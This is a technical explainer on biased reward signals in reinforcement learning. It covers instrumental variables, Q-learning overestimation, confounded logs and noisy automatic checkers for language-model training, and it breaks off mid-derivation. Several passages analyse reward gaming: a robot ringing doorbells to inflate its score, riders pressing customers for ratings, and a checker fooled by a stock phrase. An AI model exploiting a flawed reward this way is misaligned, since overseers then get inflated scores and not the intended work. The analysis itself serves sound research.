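# Reward endogeneity in reinforcement learning: how biased reward signals distort policies, and when instrumental variables can correct them

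## Observed reward, intended reward and the idea of an instrument

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving it a number, called a reward, after each action. Over many repetitions, the program comes to prefer the actions that brought higher rewards. The reward is the designers' attempt to measure how well each action served their goal. Reward endogeneity occurs when the error in that measurement is related to the situations the program was in or the actions it took, so the error does not average out even with longer training.

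The term comes from econometrics. An explanatory variable in a regression is endogenous if it is correlated with the error term, and the main remedy is an instrumental variable, or instrument: something that shifts the explanatory variable but is unrelated to the error. (The phrase "endogenous reward" also names a reward that a model generates itself, for instance from its confidence in its own output, as in Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, which is a different subject.)

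### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state s, which describes its current situation, and takes an action a. The next state S′ is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, use the example of a food-delivery platform that sets bonuses for its riders. The state is the number of monthly active users, the action is the strength of the bonus scheme, and a policy might be "raise bonuses in proportion to users".

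Each action produces an intended reward r(s,a), the quantity that the designers want the learner to maximise. Since actions have later consequences, the learner's objective is a sum over time:

r(S₀,A₀) + γ r(S₁,A₁) + γ² r(S₂,A₂) + …

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. Li and colleagues use γ = 0.95 in an application to corporate share repurchases, so a reward twenty steps away has about 36% of the weight of the same reward today.

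The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(S′,a′) ]

The value Q of an action in a given state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state onward. A learner that knows Q can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

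The difficulty is that the learner never sees r(s,a). It receives an observed reward

R = r(s,a) + ε

where ε is the reward error. Standard methods assume that E[ε | s,a] = 0: over all the occasions on which the learner takes action a in state s, the errors average to zero. This permits a great deal of noise. A single customer's rating may be nearly worthless as a measure of service, and the average of ten thousand may still be excellent. What the assumption rules out is an error whose average differs from zero for some states or actions. In that case R averages to r(s,a) + E[ε | s,a], and a learner with unlimited data will solve the Bellman equation for that sum, which is a different problem from the one its designers had in mind.

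This can easily happen on the delivery platform. Li and colleagues mention a firm that leaves indirect costs, such as riders' safety, out of its performance measure, and an evaluator who reports flattering figures because they gain from the scheme's success. The problem can also arise in a bandit problem, the one-step version of reinforcement learning, in which the learner's action brings a reward but doesn't affect later states. Zhang, Chen and Singh (2022) write in *Causal Bandits* that the performance guarantees of standard linear bandit algorithms require the explanatory variables to be uncorrelated with the error, and that economic settings very often violate this requirement.

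### Endogeneity in ordinary regression

With one step and a straight-line relationship, learning the reward is a regression. Suppose each unit of the action A adds β to the intended reward, so that R = βA + ε, leaving constants aside. Ordinary least squares fits the line that leaves the residuals uncorrelated with A. In a large sample its slope is

Cov(A,R) / Var(A) = β + Cov(A,ε) / Var(A)

If A and ε are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and the slope is correct. If they are correlated, least squares still produces residuals uncorrelated with A, but only by including the shared variation in the slope. The influence of any hidden factor that drives both is then mistaken for an effect of the action. *Instrumental Variables and 2SLS*, a chapter of course notes on political methodology, points out that collecting more data does not fix this.

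The correlation has three common sources, the most familiar of which is an omitted variable. People with more schooling earn more, but they may also have more ability, which would have raised their earnings anyway. A regression that omits ability attributes part of its effect to schooling. An omitted variable can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so an analyst who ignored the season would conclude that higher prices increase sales.

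A confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the observed reward. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, points out that statisticians traditionally started from experiments, where chance assigns the treatment, while economists started from people who choose it, usually with some purpose and some private knowledge. Reinforcement learning data are typically of the economists' kind, so confounders are to be expected. If the behaviour policy (the rule that chose the actions in the data) was a doctor or a dispatcher, it may well have used information that nobody logged. A related problem arises in imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions without using rewards. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, describes a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter straight in a persistent wind. The wind affects both the recorded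 positions and the recorded actions, and a program that ignores it learns to swerve.

Measurement error in the explanatory variable biases the estimate. Suppose the true action is A° but the log contains A = A° + v, where v is random recording noise. Substituting into R = βA° + e gives R = βA + (e − βv). Because v is part of both the recorded action and the error term, the two are correlated, and the estimated slope shrinks towards zero. If the noise has the same variance as the true action, the slope halves. Random noise in the reward enters only the error term, so it makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A noisy reward is therefore a much smaller problem than a noisy record of the action, as long as the reward noise is unrelated to what the learner did.

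Another problem is simultaneity, where two variables determine each other. A market price affects how much people buy, and how much people want to buy affects the price. Each observed pair of price and quantity is a point where a supply curve and a demand curve cross, and both curves move from day to day. Imbens shows that if their movements are unrelated, the regression slope is a weighted average of the supply and demand slopes, with weights that depend on which curve moves more, so it doesn't measure how either sellers or buyers respond to price.

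Acting on such a slope can backfire, as the economist Philip Wright saw in 1915. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) recounts his response to Henry Moore, who had found that the price of pig iron rises with the quantity produced. Wright suspected that Moore had traced something closer to a supply curve, and warned that ironmakers who doubled their output in the hope of higher prices would be disappointed. A reinforcement learner runs much the same risk, because it acts on the relationship it estimates.

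### An instrument, in numbers

Wright's solution appeared in an appendix to a 1928 book on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. A demand curve can be estimated from how price and quantity change when something shifts supply without shifting demand, and Wright used the weather for this.

Imbens repeats the exercise with 111 days of whiting sales by one dealer at New York's Fulton fish market. Regressing log quantity on log price gives a slope of −0.54, so a 10% higher price goes with about 5.4% fewer pounds sold. Storms at sea make fish harder to catch, but there is little reason to expect them to change how much fish New Yorkers want at a given price. On stormy days the log price was 0.34 higher and the log quantity 0.36 lower. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −1.08 (from unrounded figures), so buyers respond about twice as strongly as the regression suggested.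 The standard error is also larger, at 0.46 compared with 0.18 for the regression.

An instrumental variables estimate divides the change in y that goes with a change in the instrument by the corresponding change in x. In an example from *Instrumental Variables* (Cameron, 2023), a one-unit change in the instrument goes with a 2-unit increase in x and a 3-unit increase in y, so the estimated effect of x on y is 3/2.

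An invented example shows the same arithmetic with a reward. A delivery platform wants to know what rider bonuses are worth to it. The truth is that each unit of bonus adds 2 to the intended reward. Dispatchers pay 2 units more on busy evenings, and busy evenings also push up the platform's performance score for reasons unconnected with the bonus. Nobody records which evenings were busy. The platform does, however, toss a coin each evening and add one unit to the bonus if it lands heads. Call the coin Z. Four kinds of evening occur equally often:

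| Evening (unrecorded) | Coin Z | Bonus A | Intended reward 2A | Reward error ε | Observed reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Quiet | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Busy | 0 | 3 | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| Busy | 1 | 4 | 8 | +2 | 10 |

An analyst who has only Z, A and R, and runs least squares of R on A, gets a slope of Cov(A,R)/Var(A) = 4.5/1.25 = 3.6. This exceeds the true effect of 2 by Cov(A,ε)/Var(A) = 2/1.25 = 1.6, which comes from busy evenings. If a unit of bonus costs the platform 3, the bias is large enough to reverse the decision, because a bigger bonus looks profitable when each extra unit actually loses 1.

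The instrumental-variable estimate replaces both terms of the slope with covariances involving the coin:

Cov(Z,R) / Cov(Z,A) = 0.5 / 0.25 = 2

This is the true value, because Cov(Z,R) = β Cov(Z,A) + Cov(Z,ε) and the last term is zero. The coin lands heads as often on busy evenings as on quiet ones, so Z is uncorrelated with ε.

Two-stage least squares (2SLS) gives the same answer using two regressions. The first stage regresses the bonus on the coin. The average bonus is 2 after tails and 3 after heads, so the fitted bonus is 2 + Z. The second stage regresses the observed reward on the fitted bonus. The average reward is 4 when the fitted bonus is 2 and 6 when it is 3, so the slope is again 2. The first stage in effect removes the variation in bonuses that came from the dispatchers and keeps the variation that came from the coin. The two methods always agree when there is one instrument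 and one endogenous variable, but 2SLS also works with several of each.

### Relevance and exclusion

An instrument has to meet two conditions. Relevance means that it moves the variable it stands in for:

Cov(Z,A) ≠ 0

Exclusion means that it affects the observed reward only by way of the intended reward of the state and action. For the linear estimator this comes down to

Cov(Z,ε) = 0

Wu and colleagues divide the latter requirement into two conditions. The instrument must have no direct effect on the outcome, and it must be independent of the confounders. If either condition fails, Z can be correlated with the reward error, which biases the estimate.

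The analyst can check relevance in the data by running the first stage and seeing how well it fits. In the bonus example, the coin accounts for a fifth of the variance in bonuses. A non-zero correlation can still be too small for a reliable estimate. If heads added only 0.01 to the bonus, Cov(Z,A) would be 0.0025, and a chance covariance of 0.0025 between the coin and the reward error would shift the estimate by a full unit. Econometricians call such a coin a weak instrument.

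Exclusion is harder to secure, because randomising the instrument does not guarantee it. Imbens calls it the most critical and typically the most controversial of the assumptions. In one of his examples, randomly selected physicians received a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against influenza. The letter raised the vaccination rate by 11.9 percentage points and lowered flu-related hospital visits by 1.5 points, for an estimated effect of −0.125 per vaccination (standard error 0.090, so the data are also compatible with no effect). But a physician who received the letter might also have told patients to stay away from sick people, in which case some of the 1.5-point reduction would not be due to the vaccine.

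In the same experiment, most patients would have done the same with or without the letter. If the letter discouraged nobody from getting vaccinated, the ratio estimates the average effect of vaccination only for the roughly 12% of patients who got vaccinated because of the letter. This limit matters when effects differ between cases, but not in the bonus example, where every unit of bonus has the same effect.

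For rewards, the most important failure of exclusion occurs when the action itself causes the error. Suppose that riders on higher bonuses press customers harder for good ratings, and that this adds 1 to the observed reward, and nothing to the intended one, for every unit of bonus. The coin is still random, but heads raises the bonus and the bonus raises the error, so Cov(Z,ε) is now 0.25 and the ratio becomes 0.75/0.25 = 3. This correctly estimates the bonus's effect on the observed reward but overstates its effect on the intended reward by 1, because the instrument removes the confounding from busy evenings but not the inflation of the ratings.

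Regression output cannot show whether an instrument is correlated with the error ε, because ε is unobserved. Wu and colleagues list exclusion and independence among the conditions that an analyst cannot test. Imbens notes, however, that data can sometimes contradict the implications of the full set of assumptions, although no test is sure to catch every violation, even in a very large sample. The case for an instrument therefore has to rest mostly on knowledge of how the data arose.

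### The same idea in the Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning with many steps looks less like a regression, but Li and colleagues show that the resemblance is close. Write the Q-function as a weighted sum of features, φ(s,a)ᵀθ, where φ is a list of chosen functions of the state and action and θ is the list of weights to learn. Let Y = R + γ max over a′ of Q(S′,a′), the observed reward plus the estimated value of what follows. If Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating the Q-function, converges with these features, it does so at weights that satisfy

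E[ (Y − φ(S,A)ᵀθ) φ(S,A) ] = 0

This has the form of the least-squares condition, with Y as the outcome and the features as explanatory variables. A biased reward adds the term E[ε φ(S,A)], so the weights converge to the wrong values. The correction follows 2SLS by regressing the features on the instruments, then replacing the final φ(S,A) with the fitted features. The extra term becomes zero if the instruments are unrelated to ε. Because Y also contains the next state, a valid instrument must also satisfy transition irrelevance, which means that it carries no information about the next state given the current state and action. When the learner chooses new actions using its biased estimates, the data it collects can increase the original error, an effect that Li and colleagues call reinforcement bias.

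## Identifying the kind of reward error and what it does to the policy

A reward error changes the policy when it changes which action has the highest estimated value. An error that doubles every estimate can therefore leave the policy unchanged, while slight changes to a few estimates can reverse it. A small example, with variations, covers the main cases.

A delivery robot stands outside a customer's building with a parcel. At each step it can deliver, for an intended reward of 0.8, or wait, for an intended reward of 0. After a delivery, the next parcel arrives at once and the robot faces the same choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering at every step is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Waiting for one step and delivering from then on is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the best policy is to deliver at every step.

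### What a biased reward adds to Q-learning

After each step, Q-learning adjusts its weights θ by

θ ← θ + α [ R + γ max over a′ of φ(S′,a′)ᵀθ − φ(S,A)ᵀθ ] φ(S,A)

where α is a small step size and φ is again the list of features. If learning settles down, it does so where these adjustments average to zero. Writing R as r(S,A) + ε and separating the error gives

E[ ( r(S,A) + γ max over a′ of φ(S′,a′)ᵀθ − φ(S,A)ᵀθ ) φ(S,A) ] + E[ ε φ(S,A) ] = 0

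Without the last term, this is the condition for the weights the designers want. Li and colleagues use instruments to remove that term. Averaging first over occasions with the same state and action turns the term into E[ b(S,A) φ(S,A) ], where b(s,a) = E[ε | s,a] is the average error for that state and action.

The simplest choice of features is a table, with one feature for each state-action pair. The condition then becomes the Bellman equation with r + b in place of r, for every pair that occurs in the data. Whether the best policy for r + b is also best for r depends on how b varies across states and actions.

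### Noise that averages to zero

If b is zero everywhere, the extra term vanishes and the learner moves toward the correct values. Noise still slows learning and causes a separate bias along the way.

Suppose the true values of the robot's two actions are 8 and 7.2, and its current estimates are each independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The larger estimate is then 9, 9, 8.2 or 7, which averages 8.3, while the true maximum is 8. The errors average to zero, but taking the maximum favours actions with upward errors, so the update overstates the value of the previous step by an average of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

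*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) describes this effect for Q-functions stored in approximators such as neural networks, which always leave some error. If n actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −e and e, the maximum is too high by e(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions and e = 0.1, that is 0.067. If the only reward is 1 at a goal and γ is close to 1, neighbouring states differ very little in value, so repeated overestimation of that size can obscure which action leads toward the goal. Thrun and Schwartz expected failure in the worst case for any γ above 1/(1 + 0.067), or about 0.94. In their simulation of a robot with five actions, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of the less successful approximators often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

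Random rewards have the same effect even when action values are stored in a simple table. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning on roulette, with a choice of 170 bets or walking away. Almost every $1 bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 trials of every bet, Q-learning with a standard learning rate valued each bet between $22.63 and $22.67, so walking away, valued at $0, looked like the worst choice.

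Van Hasselt's remedy was to learn two Q-functions from separate experiences, using one to pick the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. An overestimate in the first then no longer inflates the value. But the method can underestimate instead. In the robot example, the first Q-function picks waiting a quarter of the time, so the average value is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 7.2 = 7.8, which is 0.2 too low. Van Hasselt also compared this method, double Q-learning, with ordinary Q-learning on a small grid with very noisy rewards. Double Q-learning's value for the starting square was about as wrong as Q-learning's, but its policies were much better.

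*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) helps explain that result. Overestimating everything by the same amount does no harm, and only differences in overestimation mislead the learner. In the paper's example, the learner first goes left or right and then picks one of several actions with random rewards. If the left side is better on average but the right side is noisier, Q-learning can prefer the right. The paper also proves a lower bound on the bias that shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of samples, so more data helps, but slowly. For ten equally good actions, rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and γ = 0.9, the bias is at least 0.09 after 100 samples of each action and at least 0.009 after 10,000.

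Overestimation is still a problem, and Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, call it pervasive. Double DQN, the usual neural-network version of van Hasselt's method, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it to evaluate the actions it chooses. Training two networks that evaluate each other's choices reduced overestimation further and gave better overall scores across 57 Atari video games. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate rates for positive and negative errors. The bounds are looser for positive errors because the maximum can amplify them, but these are upper bounds, so a particular run may not show the difference.

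This overestimation depends on the maximum in the Q-learning update. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added mean-zero noise to the next-step values of Q-learning and of SARSA, a related algorithm that averages over the actions its policy would take. Q-learning's estimates settled above the optimal values, while SARSA's were barely affected.

### A constant offset

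Suppose the platform's scoring formula adds a constant c to every reward. Each value rises by c + γc + γ²c + …, which sums to c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.1, the robot's values rise from 8 and 7.2 to 9 and 8.2. The gap is still 0.8, so the robot still delivers.

Even this harmless offset can slow learning. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states in a cycle, where one step in three brings a reward of 3. At γ = 0.8 the state values run from 3.93 to 6.15. At γ = 0.99 they run from 98.99 to 101.01, so the learner has to find the common level of about 100 before it can distinguish differences of 1 or 2. In the paper's tests, adding a constant to the rewards made standard methods perform much worse, and subtracting a running average of the rewards solved the problem.

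An offset can change the best policy when the robot can end the episode. Suppose there is only one parcel, and the episode ends when the robot delivers it. Delivering now is worth 0.8 and delivering one step later is worth 0.72, so the robot should deliver now. With an offset of 0.1, delivering now is worth 0.9, but waiting forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The best policy for the observed reward is therefore never to deliver, and any offset above about 0.089 has this effect. A negative offset can instead make it look worthwhile to end an episode that should continue.

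The offset matters here because it stops when the episode ends. As *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains, a standard learner implicitly assigns zero reward to the state after the episode ends. If the robot kept collecting 0.1 per step after its delivery, every option would again gain exactly 1.

This problem has appeared in imitation learning, where one network scores how closely the learner's behaviour resembles an expert's and the learner uses the score as its reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that if the score is always positive, the learner may keep going round in circles instead of finishing the task. Rewards learned from human preferences have a similar weakness. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), adding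 a constant to the learned function can leave its fit to the preferences unchanged, so the preferences don't determine whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy is to treat each ending as if an endless series of zero-reward steps followed it when learning the function, which gives the zero point a definite meaning.

### Errors that depend only on the state

In a variant of the earlier robot example, the supply of parcels is still endless, but the first parcel is addressed to a busy square and all later ones to side streets. The platform measures customer satisfaction with a camera, which also picks up smiling passers-by on the square. This adds 1 to the observed reward at every step the robot spends there, whichever action it takes.

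The error would be harmless if the robot had only one decision to make, because delivering would score 1.8 and waiting would score 1. But delivering takes the robot away from the square, so its observed value is 0.8 + 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 9, while waiting on the square forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The robot therefore learns to stay on the square and never deliver anything, which has an intended value of 0. No amount of further data would correct this, and exploration only helps the robot find the square sooner.

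One family of state-dependent errors is harmless even over many steps. Suppose each move from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any numerical function of the state. In the discounted sum, each state's contribution on arrival cancels its contribution on departure, leaving only −Φ(S₀), which is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such additions preserve the set of optimal policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that Φ should be bounded in endless tasks, and that setting it to zero at every terminal state is enough when episodes end. A nonzero constant Φ produces a constant offset but doesn't meet this terminal condition, which helps explain why the single-parcel robot went wrong.

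The smiles on the square would belong to this family only if the robot received 1 for each step it waited there and 10 for the step on which it left, where 10 is the total it could have collected by staying. Few measurement errors in real systems are likely to follow this pattern.

Even in a one-step choice, a reward error that depends only on the state can bias the estimated effect of the action if the model is too simple. Li and colleagues give an example based on their delivery platform. With S users and a bonus of strength A, the intended reward is θ*SA − ½A², so the best bonus is θ*S. The reward error is βS² plus noise, and the bonus affects neither this error nor future users. The platform has always paid a bonus proportional to users, A = kS. An analyst who knows the cost ½A² and regresses the rest of the reward on SA will estimate θ* + β/k. If θ* and k are both 0.25 and β is 0.05,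 the estimate is 0.45, and the recommended bonus is 80% too high. Because the bonus never varies among months with the same number of users, the regression attributes the error from the user count to the bonus. Randomly varying the bonus and adding a separate S² term to the regression would remove the bias.

### Errors that the action causes

Suppose instead that the platform counts every answered doorbell as a service to the customer. A robot that waits at the door can keep ringing and score 1 per step, while a delivery still scores 0.8. Waiting now looks better even in a one-step choice. Waiting forever has an observed value of 10, compared with 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8 for delivering once and then waiting.

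The doorbell score is a gamed metric, like the riders' inflated ratings in the bonus example. Li and colleagues model the average error in such ratings as βA², where A is the strength of the bonus, so doubling the bonus quadruples the error. This is a problem for a learner because the observed reward steers it toward the actions with the largest error. An automatic checker of a language model's answers can fail in the same way if it passes any answer containing a certain phrase, whether or not the answer is correct.

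Exploration doesn't help, because the learner's belief about the observed reward is already accurate. Ringing the bell does score 1, and more trials would only confirm that. An instrument doesn't help either, just as the coin didn't help with the inflated ratings, because anything that makes the robot wait more also makes it ring more. Correcting the error requires finding out what the customers actually received.

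### Errors from a hidden factor

In the last version of the example, the scoring formula has no bonus for ringing, and the robot learns from a log of decisions by human operators. It rains on half of all occasions. Rain lowers customers' ratings by 1 and dry weather raises them by 1, whatever the robot does. Operators don't want parcels to get wet, so they deliver on 90% of rainy occasions but 10% of dry ones. The log doesn't record the weather.

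In the log, 90% of deliveries took place in the rain. Their average error is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so their average observed reward is 0. The waiting steps were mostly dry and have an average error of +0.8, so their average observed reward is 0.8. These are the true average rewards of the two actions, but swapped. If the weather is independent from one step to the next, Q-learning on this log will converge to action values of 7.2 for delivering and 8 for waiting.

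Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, express the problem with two averages over the hidden factor u:

E[R | s, a] = Σ over u of E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ over u of E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

The first is the average reward when somebody chose action a. The second is the average if an outsider imposed action a regardless of u, which is what "do" means here. They differ only in how much weight each value of u gets. For deliveries, the average reward is −0.2 in rain and 1.8 in dry weather. In the log, these averages have weights 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0. If deliveries were imposed, the weights would be equal, which gives the correct 0.8.

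A confounded log can mislead even when every entry is accurate. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill, for reasons not recorded in the file. Severely ill patients do worse, so a beneficial treatment can look harmful. The error is treating these patients' recoveries as r(s,a), the average for all patients with the same file. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give a similar example from driving, where unrecorded road conditions affect both whether a driver brakes and whether there is an accident.

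Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a case from the video game Pong. An expert program that saw the whole screen tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. The learner studied recordings in which a mask hid the opponent, so centre shots looked better than they were. Standard deep Q-learning did not reach an effective policy from these recordings. It also failed when it played the masked game without recordings, so part of the difficulty was not seeing the opponent. But the researchers report that adding the recordings made learning worse.

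Confounding arises mainly in data from other decision-makers because they can act on information that the log omits. A learner that chooses its own actions can base them only on the recorded state and its own random draws. Given the recorded state, its choice is therefore independent of the weather, so P(u | s, a) equals P(u | s) and the two averages are equal. If the robot tossed a coin to decide between delivering and waiting, half of its deliveries would be in the rain.

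This protection is incomplete because the recorded state may itself be correlated with the error. Suppose the log includes the number of open orders, which rises when it rains. A robot that delivers more often when there are many orders will deliver more often in the rain, even though it doesn't observe the weather. Comparing the two actions at the same number of orders is still fair, but a value estimate that omits the number of orders, or fits it badly, will again attribute the rain's effect on the recorded reward to deliveries. Even after a correct comparison, an error that depends only on the state remains, and it can still mislead a learner whose actions affect which states come next.

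Random exploration can remove reward bias that comes from confounding, but not errors that the action itself causes. Li and colleagues' warning that exploration alone cannot recover the best policy when rewards are biased is therefore too broad. In their example, a company buys back its own shares in response to short-term swings in valuation, which also affect the measured return. If managers try different amounts while still watching the market, the confounding remains, whereas drawing the amounts at random would remove it. Usually, though, nobody will let a program choose share purchases or medical treatments at random.

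### Telling the cases apart

Waiting scores higher than delivering in the log whether the cause is the doorbell or the rain. Assigning the actions at random removes this advantage if rain caused it, but not if the doorbell did. An advantage that remains after randomisation could also be real, since customers may benefit when the robot waits. Finding out requires checking the intended outcome directly on at least a sample of occasions, for example by asking customers whether they got their parcels.

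| Kind of error | Effect on values | Effect on policy | Do more data or exploration help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-zero noise | Correct in the long run with a table; the max makes them too high during learning | Can mislead while estimates are rough, especially if some options are noisier than others | More data helps, slowly; an imprecise approximator may go on overestimating |
| Constant offset c | All shift by c/(1 − γ) in a continuing task | None in a continuing task; can favour staying or ending where actions end the episode | No |
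| Depends only on the state | Too high in over-rewarded states and in states that lead to them | None in a one-step choice if the model separates state from action; otherwise can draw the learner to those states | No; exploration may find those states sooner |
| Caused by the action | Too high for actions that inflate the score | Can favour those actions, even in a one-step choice | No; both confirm the inflated score |
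| Confounded by a hidden factor | Too high or too low, depending on when others chose the action | Can reverse the ranking of actions | More of the same log does not help; random actions do |

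## Telling harmless from harmful errors in automatic checkers

Many language models now learn mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. The model writes several answers to a question, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The question is the state and the whole answer is the action, so the model takes only one action per attempt. The intended reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

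A checker can compare the final answer with a reference, run a program against unit tests (which try it on a few chosen inputs), or ask another language model to judge. Each method can produce false positives, which are wrong answers that pass, and false negatives, which are correct answers that fail. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, often because of formatting, while unit tests and model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one answer checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a model judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

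### Two error rates and their effect on the ranking

Let C be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let R be the observed reward. The false-positive and false-negative rates are

ρ+ = P(R = 1 | C = 0)  and  ρ− = P(R = 0 | C = 1)

A wrong answer earns ρ+ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ−. The difference is J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, which statisticians call Youden's index, so

E[R | C] = ρ+ + J × C

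Suppose a checker's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is correct. If it accepts wrong answers at rate ρ+ and rejects correct ones at rate ρ−, a policy that is right with probability p has an average observed reward of ρ+ + Jp, where J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, J is 0.7, so a policy that is right 90% of the time scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, and one that is right 30% of the time scores 0.31. The errors shrink the gap between the two policies from 0.6 to 0.42, but the better policy still scores higher, as it does whenever J is positive. The policies score the same when J is zero, and their order reverses when J is negative.

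These errors average +ρ+ for a wrong answer and −ρ− for a correct one, so the reward is endogenous. It is still usable because the errors only add a constant and shrink the differences between answers.

This argument applies to one question at a time. Suppose a checker has no false positives, but J is 0.9 for algebra and 0.1 for geometry, and the two subjects are equally common. A policy that is right on 60% of algebra and 40% of geometry scores 0.29. One that is right on 40% of algebra and 80% of geometry scores 0.22, although it is right more often overall. A perfect policy would still score highest, but if a model can improve at one subject only by getting worse at the other, training may favor the less accurate policy.

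### Random errors during training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the group of answers to the same question, divided by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes ρ+. The expected advantage of a correct answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed reward. In the simplest version of their model, the probability w of a wrong answer changes at the rate

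dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w² (1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything multiplying J is positive apart from the minus sign, so J alone sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear and noise only slows the process. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

They tested this by randomly flipping unit-test results while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt. After training, it solved 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. At J = 0.3, it solved 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives but 14.6% when all were false positives, so the result depends on more than J even when errors are random. The experiment supports the prediction about direction, but the noisy runs were still behind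 when training stopped, so it can't show that they would have caught up.

Larger amounts of noise can appear to do surprisingly little harm. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for selected questions, so that every correct answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, training collapsed.

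Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why flipping whole groups does so little harm. A flip turns every advantage A in the group into −A. If the probability of a flip is f, the average advantage is (1 − f)A − fA = (1 − 2f)A, so at 40% it keeps its sign and a fifth of its size. Flipping individual answers instead distorts the comparisons within a group. When Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, its best score was 0.900 with no noise, 0.891 with 10% of groups flipped and 0.864 with 10% of individual answers flipped. The last figure comes from only two runs, but it is evidence against the view of Lv and colleagues that flips of individual answers hardly matter.

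The 72.02% is also weaker evidence of learning from noisy rewards than it seems. When Lv and colleagues rewarded the model just for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers, it peaked at 70.21% before declining. This suggests that much of the improvement came from abilities the model already had. Gupta and Joshi note that another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that a model's tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well it already suits the task.

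### When random errors do real damage

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) found much larger losses from random flips. At the rates in the example above, ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, Qwen3-1.7B reached 39.7% on a mathematics benchmark instead of 48.9%. At rates of 0.3 and 0.4, Qwen3-4B reached 24.9% instead of 52.2%. On easier school problems, Llama-3.2-1B reached 35.0% instead of 65.7% at rates of 0.4 and 0.5, but Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points at rates of 0.3 and 0.4.

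One reason for such losses is that training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The learner maximises its average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its answer probabilities have moved. Random errors multiply the reward differences by J but leave the penalty unchanged. For a single question, the best policy under this penalty satisfies

odds of a correct answer = original odds × exp(J/β)

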